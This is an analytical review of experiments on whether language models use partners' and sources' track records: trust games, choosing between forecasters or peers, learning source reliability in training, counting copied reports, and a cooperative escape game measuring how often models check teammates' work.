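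They published each model's profit as a share of the most a sender could have made by knowing the receiver's behaviour in advance. We can calculate the average transfer from this share. For example, the "helpful" o3-mini made 92 per cent of the possible $100 against the receiver that kept everything, so it must have sent $8 over ten rounds, or $0.80 per round.

| Model and instruction | Receiver returns nothing | Receiver returns half | Receiver returns everything |
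|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, profit-maximizing | $2.60 | $4.90 | $4.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1, profit-maximizing | $0.70 | $7.00 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1, risk-seeking | $4.30 | $9.70 | $9.70 |
| o3-mini, profit-maximizing | $0 | about $0 | $1.00 |
| o3-mini, helpful | $0.80 | $9.40 | $9.40 |
| o3-mini, risk-seeking | $10 | $10 | $10 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from the same family as ChatGPT-3.5, sent nearly twice as much to the receiver that returned half as to the one that kept everything. The two receivers differed only in what they returned, so the model was responding to their behavior. This is strong evidence against the claim that models of this generation couldn't adjust to a partner. However, GPT-3.5-turbo's trust was poorly calibrated. It kept sending $2.60 per round to a receiver that never returned anything, and it sent only about half of its money to profitable receivers, even though every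 dollar it sent them made a profit.

o3-mini sent almost nothing to anyone when instructed to be a profit-maximizer, and everything to everyone when instructed to be a risk-seeker. When instructed to be helpful, it distinguished the bad receiver from the good ones very well. An experimenter who had tried only the first two instructions would have concluded that it couldn't learn about a partner.

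Some of the models' written reasoning suggests why the profit instruction had this effect. In the first round, o3-mini called the exchange a "one-shot game" and sent nothing. In a later round, it cited the record of "zero transfers and no returned funds" as a reason to keep sending nothing, although the receiver couldn't have returned money it was never sent. Li and colleagues interpret this as a failure to plan ahead. The instructions may also have contributed, because they described the receiver both as a randomly matched stranger whom the sender would not knowingly meet and as the same person in every round. DeepSeek-R1 went back and forth in its reasoning over whether it would face one receiver or ten.

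DeepSeek-R1 could have chosen its transfers without theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another agent thinks and wants, though Li and colleagues credit it with early signs of that ability. The prompt contained the average amounts sent and returned, so the model only had to divide one by the other to see whether sending was profitable. The experiment is therefore more a test of whether a model uses a reliability estimate than of whether it can form one. DeepSeek-R1 did fairly well on that test. Under the profit instruction, it made 93, 90 and 75 per cent of the maximum against the three receivers. A sender who risked $1 in the first round and then sent everything or nothing would make 99, 97 and 94 per cent.

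In one of their checks, leaving the average return out of the prompt made no substantial difference to how o1-mini or GPT-4o-mini played. This is unsurprising for o1-mini, which sent nothing under the profit instruction anyway. It is harder to explain for GPT-4o-mini, whose profits imply that it sent about $0.60 per round to the receiver that kept everything and $4.90 to the one that returned half. It could only have told the two receivers apart from information in the prompt.

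### Two models playing each other

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had language models play both roles over several rounds. They ran 16 pairs of GPT-4 players and 16 pairs of GPT-3.5 players, with a different persona for each player in a pair. They looked for three patterns they had found in human play: receivers usually return more than the sender gave up, the share returned stays stable until the last round, and the amounts don't fluctuate often. The first two patterns each appeared in 14 of the GPT-4 pairs, and the third appeared in all 16. The patterns were less common in the GPT-3.5 pairs, appearing in 10, 9 and 7 respectively.

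None of this is evidence of learning. A sender that gives up $5 every round and a receiver that returns $7 every round would match the human patterns perfectly, even though neither ever changes its behavior. Xie and colleagues counted steadiness as a sign of human-like play, whereas Hang and colleagues counted it as a defect. Steady transfers can be appropriate with a steady partner. An experimenter has to control the partner's behavior to find out whether the transfers depend on it, but here the partner was another model.

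### Why a transfer is not a measure of trust

Xie and colleagues' other experiments are more useful here because they separate the motives for sending money. In their human comparison study, people sent an average of $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot send anything back. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30, respectively. If the motives simply add up, the hope of a return accounts for $2.40 of what people sent and only $0.60 of what GPT-4 sent. A model that gives away $6.30 with no prospect of repayment will also send a good deal to an unreliable partner, even if it estimates that partner's reliability perfectly.

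Willingness to take a risk can depend on whether another person is involved. Xie and colleagues offered players a choice between a fixed sum and a 46 per cent chance of a better outcome. Among the GPT-4 personas, 72 per cent took the risk when the outcome depended on another player's decision, compared with 21 per cent when it depended on a gamble. The human figures were 54 and 29 per cent. The players knew that the odds were the same in both cases, so a difference in estimated reliability can't explain the gap.

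Personas also change how much a model sends. One GPT-4 persona expressed "a strong belief in the goodness of humanity" and sent all $10, while another, an analyst, mentioned knowing nothing about the other player and sent $5. Both personas ran on the same weights, and neither had any evidence about the receiver.

The amount a model sends can also be too coarse a measure to show changes in its trust. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) used 36 versions of an investment game and found that models mostly sent nothing, everything or a simple fraction of the budget. A model might therefore raise its estimate of a partner considerably and still send half.

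So flat transfers show at most that the model did not use a reliability estimate to set the amount, and it may still have one.

### Trust after an exploitative record

*Social Priors*, from October 2026, shows how far estimates and transfers can diverge. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on invented articles, policy briefs and forum threads about how people use AI. The prosocial set of documents said that users mostly want to help others, and the antisocial set said that they mostly want to exploit them. Each set contained 12,358 documents built from the same 1,625 scenarios. Each model then saw a record of three or ten exchanges between the other player and earlier participants, and was asked how much of $10 it would send. The record was complete before the test began, so the experiment measures how a model responds to it, not how a model learns from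 round to round.

The prosocial models sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.30 after ten, which looks like plain overtrust. The ten exchanges began with the same three, so the models had even less reason to send money after the longer record. *Social Priors* warns that transfers alone do not establish misplaced trust, and its prosocial models gave more to AI users in a dictator game, so generosity may explain part of the $4.30. It can't explain all of it, because generous models should have sent money after three exchanges too. Something about the longer record made the models more willing to send money, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

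The clearest case followed ten reciprocal exchanges with someone described as an AI user. The prosocial and antisocial models both predicted that they would get about $15 back if they sent $10, so by their own forecasts both should have sent everything. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial models $3.70.

The experimenters also replaced the other player's decision with a random device that had the same record. After ten exploitative exchanges, the antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 when the device decided the return. A sender who cared only about the money returned would treat the two alike. The models may have taken a person's low returns as a sign of bad character and the device's as bad luck. The gap was much smaller, though, in another openly available model, OLMo-3.1-32B, which sent $1.50 to a person and $3.50 with the device after the same training.

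Another experiment in *Social Priors* produced a flat response that is harder to interpret. Before an ambiguous request, the experimenters showed the models five earlier requests from the same user that implied either good or exploitative purposes. The versions without antisocial training were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to attribute bad intent after the exploitative history than after the good one. In the antisocial version, the difference was zero. That version attributed bad intent to 99 per cent of such requests when it had no history, and a good history did not lower that rate.

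Either a static policy or a reliability estimate with a very strong prior would produce this result. If a model starts as though 990 of its last 1,000 encounters had been bad, five good ones lower its estimated chance of a bad encounter only from 99 per cent to 98.5 per cent. An experimenter would need a much longer run of good encounters to distinguish the two explanations.

### Other repeated games of 2026

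Some newer experiments replace the amounts sent with a choice to cooperate or defect. In an early example, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that models did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) calls its version a trust game, although nobody sends money. After each round the game continues with a fixed probability, and most models earned the most per round when the expected length was about 13 rounds.

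*Interactive Benchmarks* also reports a betrayal rate, which is how often a model defects right after its opponent has cooperated. A model could have a low rate because it cooperates with everyone or because it rewards good partners. Distinguishing the two would require also knowing how often the model defects after its opponent defects, which the paper does not report. Even that comparison would only show whether the model responds to the last round, which it could do by following a simple reactive rule.

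In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), models play a trust game over many rounds but never meet the same partner twice. After each exchange, both players broadcast an assessment of how the other behaved. A sender has no history with its partner, so it has to judge the partner by what others report. This is closer to much of economic life than playing 50 rounds with one stranger, but the sender must also decide whether to trust the reports, which may be wrong.

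### Rising transfers, and what else to measure

A sender can raise its transfers with a good partner and lower them with a bad one without estimating the partner's reliability. Suppose it starts by sending $2, then always sends whatever it got back in the previous round, up to $10. It only has to remember that one amount. With a receiver that returns half of the tripled money, it sends $2, $3, $4.50 and $6.75, and reaches the limit in the fifth round. With a receiver that returns a fifth, its transfers shrink to about 26 cents by the same round. Transfers grow whenever the receiver returns more than a third, which is exactly when sending is profitable.

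The copying rule and the counting formula lead to different behaviour after a single bad round. Suppose a receiver has returned half for 20 rounds and then returns nothing once. A copying sender then sends nothing, and never sends again because the receiver has nothing to return. The counting formula from the checking example gives a probability of 21/23, or 91 per cent, that the receiver will return half next time. Sending is profitable when that probability is above 67 per cent, so a sender who used the formula would continue to send everything.

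Transfers would also rise under a fixed schedule, such as sending a dollar more each round, but a sender following it would lose $55 in ten rounds to a receiver that kept everything.

An experimenter can separate generosity from expectation of repayment by repeating the dictator game for each partner, with the same record in view. The sender needs to see the record because they may feel less generous towards someone who has cheated, regardless of whether they expect repayment. A random device with the same odds of repayment can similarly help separate the sender's attitude to risk from their expectations of the partner.

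*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes a partner-choice game that controls for both motives more directly. The model must choose between a receiver who returned half in earlier games and one who returned nothing. A generous model and a cautious one should make the same choice if they want their money back. In another pair of the paper's games, the receiver fails to repay in the same way but apologizes in only one, so a difference in transfers would show how much the model trusts words.

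Varying the multiplier would help measure trust in models that only ever send everything or nothing. If the experimenter multiplies transfers by *m*, sending is profitable when the receiver returns more than 1/*m* of the multiplied amount. A model that sends at a multiplier of 3 but not at 2 is acting as though the receiver returns between a third and a half. Finding this switching point after 5, 10 and 20 rounds could show that the model's estimate is changing even when its transfers at the usual multiplier are not. It would also help to tell the sender after every round what the receiver would have returned from a full $10, so that a model that starts by sending nothing, as o3-mini did, can still learn about the receiver.

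The easiest addition is to ask the model in each round to predict how much its partner will return. If the predictions follow the partner's behavior but the transfers don't change, the model has an estimate and isn't acting on it. Predictions can't replace the other measures, though, because a model may predict correctly when asked but not use that prediction when deciding how much to send.

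## Choosing between sources with different track records

A track record can also help a model decide whose answer to believe. Developmental psychologists devised the standard test of whether young children use track records this way. Two people name objects the child already knows, one correctly and the other incorrectly. They then give different names for an object the child has never seen. Koenig and colleagues found in 2004 that preschoolers preferred the name given by the person who had been accurate. Pasquini and colleagues reported in 2007 that four-year-olds track how accurate informants are relative to each other.

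The test works because the child can tell which informant is right about the familiar objects but not about the new one. If the child consistently prefers one informant's answer about the new object, that preference must come from the informants' track records.

Later experiments, which Guan summarizes, found that children also limit how broadly they apply a person's track record. They distinguish people who were right on their own from people who were right with help, and they expect a specialist's knowledge to have limits. They assume more readily that a person's incompetence extends to new subjects than that a person's expertise does.

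### Reading a record and acting on it

Guan's twenty-week log lists every forecast next to what the river did, so a model needs no knowledge of rivers to work out that one forecaster was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. Guan gave the log to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a new river forecast was to be true when either the better or the worse forecaster endorsed it.

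All six models rated the forecast higher when it came from the better forecaster. They also almost always chose to consult the better forecaster, but the ratings are more informative because the difference between them can be compared with what the track records justify. The counting formula gives 86 per cent for 18 successes out of 20 and 50 per cent for 10 out of 20, so the ratings should differ by about 36 points if the two possible river levels are equally likely beforehand.

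| Model | Difference between the two ratings |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 |

GPT-5's apparent underuse of the record may just be a miscount. Its average count for the better forecaster was 14.25, which corresponds to 69 per cent. If it counted the other forecaster's record correctly, its ratings should differ by 19 points, and they did. The match could be a coincidence. Guan ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, which may explain the miscount. Claude Haiku 4.5's average count, by contrast, was exactly right, but its ratings differed by about seven points less than that count warranted. Llama's average count was no lower than GPT-5's, so at least part of Llama's shortfall must come from how it used the record.

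The models also differed in how far they generalized from the track record. Guan asked about other facts to do with the same river, such as whether the ford was deeper before the bridge was built. On these claims, Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen favoured the better forecaster by 19 to 25 points and GPT-5 by about 13, while Llama did not favour that forecaster at all. Llama seems to have treated the log as evidence only about forecasts.

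In another version, the better forecaster explained how they made their forecasts. In some prompts they read a marked post in the water, and in others a river spirit told them. Their record was the same, but the spirit explanation reduced all six models' preference for the better forecaster on natural causes by about 5 to 18 points. GPT-5 ended up trusting that forecaster slightly less than the worse one. This resembles how children discount people who were right with help, but Haiku and Qwen reacted about as strongly when the forecaster claimed only an intuitive sense of the river. For those two models, the lack of a checkable method may have mattered more than the spirit.

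The earlier finding that a good record hardly helps with claims about spirits may be a result of low starting ratings. Those claims started between 0 and 7 on the scale, and a model that rates a claim as almost certainly false will not raise its rating much on anyone's word. Guan told the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where spirits are taken to exist, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The better record still added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual claims for Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, compared with 25 or 26 points for natural ones. Those three models apparently treated the record as irrelevant to spirits. For Qwen, the better record now raised ratings about equally for both kinds of claim, so the low starting point probably explains why it had made little difference to spiritual claims before. Guan collected only one response per prompt, so small differences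 mean little.

### Peers whose past answers carry no marks

Zhou and colleagues set a harder task, because their histories show what each peer answered but not who was right. In one example, the question was the date of the first day of spring in the United States. George answered 21 March, and the other three peers answered 1 April, 21 April and 21 May. A model that knows the date can judge these answers, just as a child can judge whether someone has named a familiar object correctly. It learns little about the peers from a question it can't answer itself.

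The swap test described earlier used two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. Zhou and colleagues first trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Here, the model earned a reward for a correct final answer. During training, the peer with the perfect record was also right on the new question, and the researchers swapped the peers' roles only in the test.

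On mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent when it saw only the peers' answers, and from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent when it also saw their reasoning. Across both models, both subjects (mathematics and programming) and both formats, accuracy fell in five of eight comparisons and rose in three. The test sets were small. The mathematics percentages all fit a set of 37 problems, which would mean Qwen got four fewer problems right with answers only and two fewer with reasoning.

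When both peers were wrong and Qwen saw only their answers, it solved 5.4 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 64.9 per cent for a version trained without peers. So Qwen nearly always adopted one of the two answers it saw. If it had always followed the peer with the better record, the swap should also have reduced its accuracy to about 5 per cent. Accuracy fell only to 62.2 per cent, so Qwen must have chosen between the two peers mainly by what they said in the current round.

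### When a model should ignore the record

A mathematician who can check a proof doesn't need to know how often its author has been right. A model that can check its peers' reasoning might be equally justified in ignoring their track records, though how accurate its checks must be to justify this depends on what those records are.

Suppose a model knows that one peer was right in all five past rounds and the other in none, and that exactly one of them is right now. The counting formula gives them reliabilities of 6/7 and 1/7. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 36/49, and the chance of the reverse is 1/49, so the odds are 36 to 1 in favour of the first peer. If the model's own check points to the second peer, it should side with that peer only if such checks are right more than 36 times in 37 (about 97 per cent).

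Qwen's checks were not that good. Even when it could see the peers' reasoning, it got 81 to 87 per cent of the mathematics problems right, whichever peer had the correct answer. If it could tell who had been right in the past, it should have followed the record. A small model may not have been able to tell, since it would have had to solve the old problems to know which answers were correct. Even so, it had a strong incentive to learn, because a model that always followed the better record during training would have scored 100 per cent.

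Zhou and colleagues call the failure a "lack of historical trust". Their evidence comes from two trained models with three billion parameters each. They didn't run the swap on a larger model given the history and the new question together, so the result doesn't show that current models ignore a track record in an ordinary prompt.

### Writing a profile before seeing the question

Their remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two steps. The model first receives only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then receives these profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Because the model writes the profiles before it sees the new answers, it can't base them on those answers.

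Even without training, the split raised Qwen's accuracy on programming problems with answers only from 50.0 to 75.7 per cent, and Llama's from 37.8 to 63.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues then had the model end its profile by naming the most trustworthy peer, and rewarded it when the name was right. After this training, Qwen scored 81.1 per cent in mathematics with answers only and 100 per cent with reasoning.

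The same reward lowered Qwen's accuracy in answers-only mathematics from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent when the model saw everything in one prompt. Accuracy fell because the model learned to guess which peer was reliable from the current round instead of the history. This supports the idea that the order in which the model receives information matters, not just the extra reward.

The perfect scores did not require any ability to solve the problems. One peer was always right, so a model could score 100 per cent by identifying that peer and copying its answers.

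A larger test used four peers and two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which covers very difficult science. In the version with deceptive peers, another language model wrote a justification of the right answer for one peer and persuasive arguments for wrong answers for the other three. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer in at least 85 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Qwen 3-8B scored 82 to 87 per cent on MMLU-Pro but only 40 to 42 per cent on GPQA. The peers' past answers were not marked right or wrong, so Qwen's low GPQA score probably reflects its weak knowledge of science more than its ability to track which peer has been right.

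A longer track record did not consistently help. With reasoning visible and histories of two, five and eight rounds, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 88.9, 93.3 and 96.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen 3-4B scored 84.4, 90.0 and 85.6 per cent. These differences are a few questions out of 90.

### When a trusted peer goes wrong

With the profile, the swap had a much larger effect on some models. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, which had no extra training, fell from 96.7 to 46.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro when it saw only answers and wrote a free-form profile. Its accuracy fell by more than 40 points in four of eight comparisons and by at least 30 in the rest. This is good evidence that its reliance depended on the history.

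GPT-5-mini identified the reliable peer almost perfectly on MMLU-Pro but never lost more than 10 points under the swap, so it evidently still relied mostly on its own judgement. Asking either model only to name the best peer would not have revealed this difference.

The swap is designed to make the record misleading, so Gemini's large losses don't prove that it relied on its peer too much. A fairer test compares the gains from following a good record with the losses when the record misleads. After five successes out of five, the counting formula gives the trusted peer a 1 in 7 chance of being wrong next time. If one question in seven were like those in the swap test, Gemini would average 89.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro with its peers' help, compared with 85.6 per cent without peers, so deferring would still be worthwhile. On GPQA, the same calculation gives 88.6 per cent with help, compared with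 90.0 per cent without it, a difference of less than one question in the 40 that Zhou and colleagues used.

The profile made Gemini more vulnerable when all its peers were wrong. When it saw only its peers' answers, it scored 72.5 per cent on GPQA if it knew nothing about their past, but 35.0 per cent if it had first named the peer it trusted most. Zhou and colleagues reduced this effect by having the model solve the question alone first, then consider its own solution alongside its peers' answers. This raised its accuracy with uniformly wrong peers to 55.0 per cent, still far below the 90.0 per cent it scored without peers.

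These experiments would be more informative if each peer were right some of the time. If one peer had been right in four of five rounds and the other in one, the record would favour the better peer by about 6 to 1, and a model should overrule the record when its own checks are right more than 86 per cent of the time. If the peers had been right in three rounds and two, the threshold would be 64 per cent. An experimenter could measure how well a model checks answers without any history, then vary the record and see whether the model starts to overrule it near the threshold. Guan's forecasters have mixed records, but the models could not check the forecasts themselves, so that experiment can't show how they weigh a record against their own judgement.

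### Learning about sources during training

In the work described so far, the track record was always in the model's input. A model could also learn during training which sources are reliable, and then absorb more from them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

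The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained the model on two kinds of text. The first was questions and answers about the people, such as what "xyz" did (she was a queen). The second was short definitions that linked an alias to a real name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as the names of two sources. One source's definitions always agreed with the answers, and the other's never did.

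Next, they trained the model on new definitions from both sources, this time without questions. All the new definitions were true, and the model learned to predict both sets equally well. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, it answered correctly more often about those the reliable source had defined. The effect was small but held up across 20 repetitions with different random strings. Since the strings meant nothing beforehand, the model must have learned the difference between the sources from the first round of training.

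Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested sources that were only partly reliable. When both sources were right half the time, the model treated them alike. As one became more reliable and the other less, the difference in how much the model used them grew. When the good source was right 95 per cent of the time and the bad source 5 per cent, the model made more use of the good source's occasional false definitions than of the bad source's occasional true ones, even though it had seen answers that contradicted those false definitions. In both this model and Gemini 3 Flash under the swap, a source's good reputation outweighed direct evidence.

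The model may have learned to distrust the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one. When the researchers asked it directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions from a source it had not seen before than on definitions from the reliable source. They could not explain this result, and when they combined the two rounds of training, the model did better on the reliable source's definitions.

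Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the difference between sources arises partly from how training updates the model. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction. They found that definitions from the reliable source pushed the weights in a direction more similar to the push from the related questions, so learning these definitions also improves the answers. The model probably doesn't recall which source told it something and then decide whether to believe it, since a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity while it answered could not tell which source had defined an alias. If this explanation is right, a model can favour one source over another without having any estimate of reliability that it could report.

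*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which the model infers during training that a source is reliable, because the source's reliability best explains the answers the model sees. Neither explanation shows whether the effect matters in ordinary training. The effect was barely noticeable in models with fewer than a billion parameters and grew with size, which suggests that it could be stronger in today's models, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data. Real training text gives a model fewer chances to compare sources. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), models seldom see several documents on the same subject together, and models trained with source labels on each document are still small prototypes.

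### Several reports of one observation

A source's track record helps a model judge how much to trust a single report from it. To combine reports, the model must also know how many separate observations they contain, because the same measurement can reappear as a quotation, a summary and a summary of the summary. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to count each observation once (*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*).

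In one of their examples, the initial probability that a valve is open is 65 per cent. Ava, who has made eight correct measurements and two incorrect ones, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and, without measuring anything, also writes that the valve is open.

When a source with *c* correct and *w* incorrect past measurements reports that the answer is yes, the odds of yes change as follows:

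new odds = old odds × (*c* + 1) / (*w* + 1)

This is the counting formula in another form. Ava's report multiplies the odds by 9/3, which raises the probability from 65 to 85 per cent. Cleo's report should not change that probability, because it is not a separate measurement. A model that treated it as one, by someone with Ava's record, would raise the probability to 94 per cent. If Ava herself had measured again and got the same result, the correct probability would be 93 per cent. Her second measurement adds slightly less than another person's would because, if she is unreliable, both of her measurements are suspect.

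Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, in two ways. The simpler method taught each model the correct probability for individual sets of reports. The fuller method also penalized the model if its confidence changed when a copied report was added, or changed by the wrong amount when a new measurement was added. The prompts always identified the copied reports. The researchers measured confidence by how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no" as its next word, so the results may not apply to probabilities that a model states in words.

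After eight copies of one observation in a row, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the models with the simpler training had shifted by 1.0 and 1.1 on average. In the valve example, an upward shift of 1.0 would raise the probability from 85 to about 94 per cent. With the fuller training, the shifts were about 0.1, which would raise the probability to only about 86 per cent. The fuller training also reduced the error in the models' response to new measurements by 41 and 44 per cent.

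A model that ignored all reports would also ignore every copy, so Huang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts in which the same person reported the same result, once as a copy and once as a new measurement. After the simpler training, the models' confidence differed between the two prompts by only 3 and 7 per cent of the amount the Bayesian calculation required, compared with about 78 and 77 per cent after the fuller training.

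Part of this improvement may come from seeing copies during training. The examples for the simpler method contained none, so those models had no reason to learn that a copy adds no new information. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods used different examples, and say that their results apply to the whole training procedure. Both versions of each model had special training, so the comparison also doesn't show how an ordinary model treats copies. Outside the experiment, a model would often have to work out which reports share an origin.

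The improvement was much smaller when the prompts used starting probabilities and track records that had not appeared in training. The error in response to new measurements fell by only 11 and 14 per cent, and the models' probabilities for individual sets of reports were slightly worse than with the simpler method. Every source in the training examples had been right more often than wrong. The new records included sources that had been wrong more often than right, so their reports should count as evidence against what they claim. If someone with one correct and four incorrect measurements reports that the valve is open, the probability that it is open should fall from 65 to 43 per cent. A model that had learned only to raise its confidence by more for better records would get this wrong. Similar errors occur when a prompt simply states how accurate a source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*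 (2026) found that two models moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 0 per cent.

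## Paying to check a teammate's work

One way to distinguish trust from generosity is to measure how often a player checks on its partner. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. The paper's trusting player starts by paying to check every move its partner makes. Once the partner's good moves outnumber its bad ones by a set margin, the player keeps cooperating but checks only occasionally. Under this definition, a player that keeps checking every move doesn't trust its partner, even if it cooperates just as much.

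Chen measured trust in language models in much the same way, by how often a model pays to check its teammates' work.

### The escape game

Four agents, A, B, C and D, play a series of games in which they try to escape from a room. In each game, every agent gets its own simple arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together make a password. The model under test plays A, B and C. A script plays D, so Chen could choose the games in which D answers correctly.

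Agents can't see each other's puzzles or answers, only a public list of who endorses an answer to each puzzle. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. If its solution matches the existing answer, its name joins the list of endorsers. Otherwise, the list shows that the puzzle has two rival answers.

The right password lets every surviving agent escape, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates a random agent. Each agent starts with four coins. Those who escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the rest score zero.

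The game never announces that D was wrong. The others can work it out if one of them solves D's puzzle and gets a different answer. They may also suspect it when a volunteer dies, although a death shows only that at least one of the four answers was wrong.

Chen recorded how many checks the model made per game and what share of them were on D's puzzle. The number of checks must be a total for A, B and C, because it exceeds four for some models and no single agent can afford more than four. Both measures exclude games in which D was wrong, because an error can prompt extra checks in the same game regardless of what is in the model's memory.

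In every condition except the memoryless baseline, the model carried a running summary from game to game.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
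| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

### Whose work the models stopped checking

With a summary and a reliable D, the first four models in the table made 58 to 85 per cent fewer checks than without memory. GPT-5.4-mini made about 41 per cent fewer and Gemini 2.5 Flash 8 per cent fewer. Chen describes GPT-5.4-mini's fall as small but statistically significant in the main results, but as not significant in the appendix.

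Chen interprets the fall in checks as trust in D, who has proved reliable, but most of the checks that disappeared were on other teammates. Multiplying each model's total number of checks by the share that went to D's puzzle gives approximately how many times it checked D.

| Model | Checks of D per game, no memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
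| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.12 |

GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer checks per game when it had a summary, and only about 0.14 of those were checks of D. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 2.01 and 0.08. Neither model had checked D much to begin with. Without memory, every model checked only the first or second puzzle in the first round and moved on to the others later. D always had the fourth puzzle, so a team that finished quickly never reached it. Giving D a random puzzle number in each game would remove this problem.

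The models mainly stopped checking copies of themselves. The puzzles were easy, so these copies were presumably reliable too, and the models may have come to trust the whole team. They may also have learned a routine. Three agents without memory might all pay to check the same puzzle, whereas agents with notes could learn that one check is enough, or that the team does well when an agent volunteers in the first round. Either lesson would reduce checking without making any agent trust D more.

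Chen considers whether the summary simply tells agents to stop checking, and replies that noting a partner's track record and acting on it is what trust based on history means. That reply works if the summary records what D did, but not if it records only what works for the team. As evidence that agents rely on D's record, Chen quotes an Opus agent which wrote that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escaped in one round, but this describes the team rather than D. Chen has published the raw logs, so anyone could count how many of the agents' reasons mention D.

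### A clean record compared with one failure

A better test of whether the model responds to D is to compare a clean record with one that contains a single failure, keeping the summary in both cases. This is better because a team has about the same chance to develop a routine with either record.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made more than four times as many checks when D had failed once as when D had a clean record. GPT-5.4-mini made twice as many, although Chen classes it as a model that forms only weak trust. Opus and GPT-5.1 each made nearly 0.8 more checks per game. Sonnet's total did not change, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer checks.

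An early disaster could also lead a team to check everybody more often by disrupting its routine, because a team that loses a volunteer in its first game may take longer to discover that volunteering early works. Checks of D are therefore more informative, and four of the six models made clearly more of them. GPT-5.1's checks of D rose from about one in every 17 games to more than one in every two. These increases are the best evidence in the experiment that models learn about a particular partner.

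Sonnet checked D about as often when D had one failure on its record as when it had none. But when D had failed in both of the first two games, Sonnet checked it about 1.2 times per game, more than twice as often as with a clean record. Sonnet may have treated a single early error as bad luck.

Chen ran each model only five times with an always-reliable D and ten times with each pattern of failures, so one unusual run makes up a fifth of the average for a clean record. Chen calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the runs and recalculating the average, which is sensible when games within a run affect each other. But five runs can produce only 126 different samples, and intervals from so few runs tend to be too narrow. Chen's intervals for checking are also for changes from the memoryless baseline, so they don't show whether Opus's increase of 0.78 after one failure, or Flash's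 decrease of 0.52, is more than chance.

The conditions also differed in length. Runs with a failure lasted 11 games, while runs with a clean record continued "to convergence". A model that makes five checks in each of its first three games and none after that averages 1.36 checks per game over 11 games but 0.75 over 20, so longer clean-record runs would make the model look more trusting in that condition. The clean-record average is also biased in the other direction, because it includes the first game, when the model knows least about its teammates, and the one-failure average does not. Comparing only the second to eleventh games in both conditions would remove both biases.

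### Suspecting one teammate or all of them

After a failure, a model can check the culprit more or check everyone more. Chen distinguishes the two by comparing the share of checks that went to D, the culprit, after one failure with the share in the memoryless baseline. D's share rose from 7 per cent in the baseline to 48 per cent after the failure for GPT-5.1, and from 3 to 28 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus and Sonnet it stayed at about 24 or 25 per cent, the share expected if checks were spread evenly over the four puzzles. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro single out the culprit, while the two Claude models recheck the whole team.

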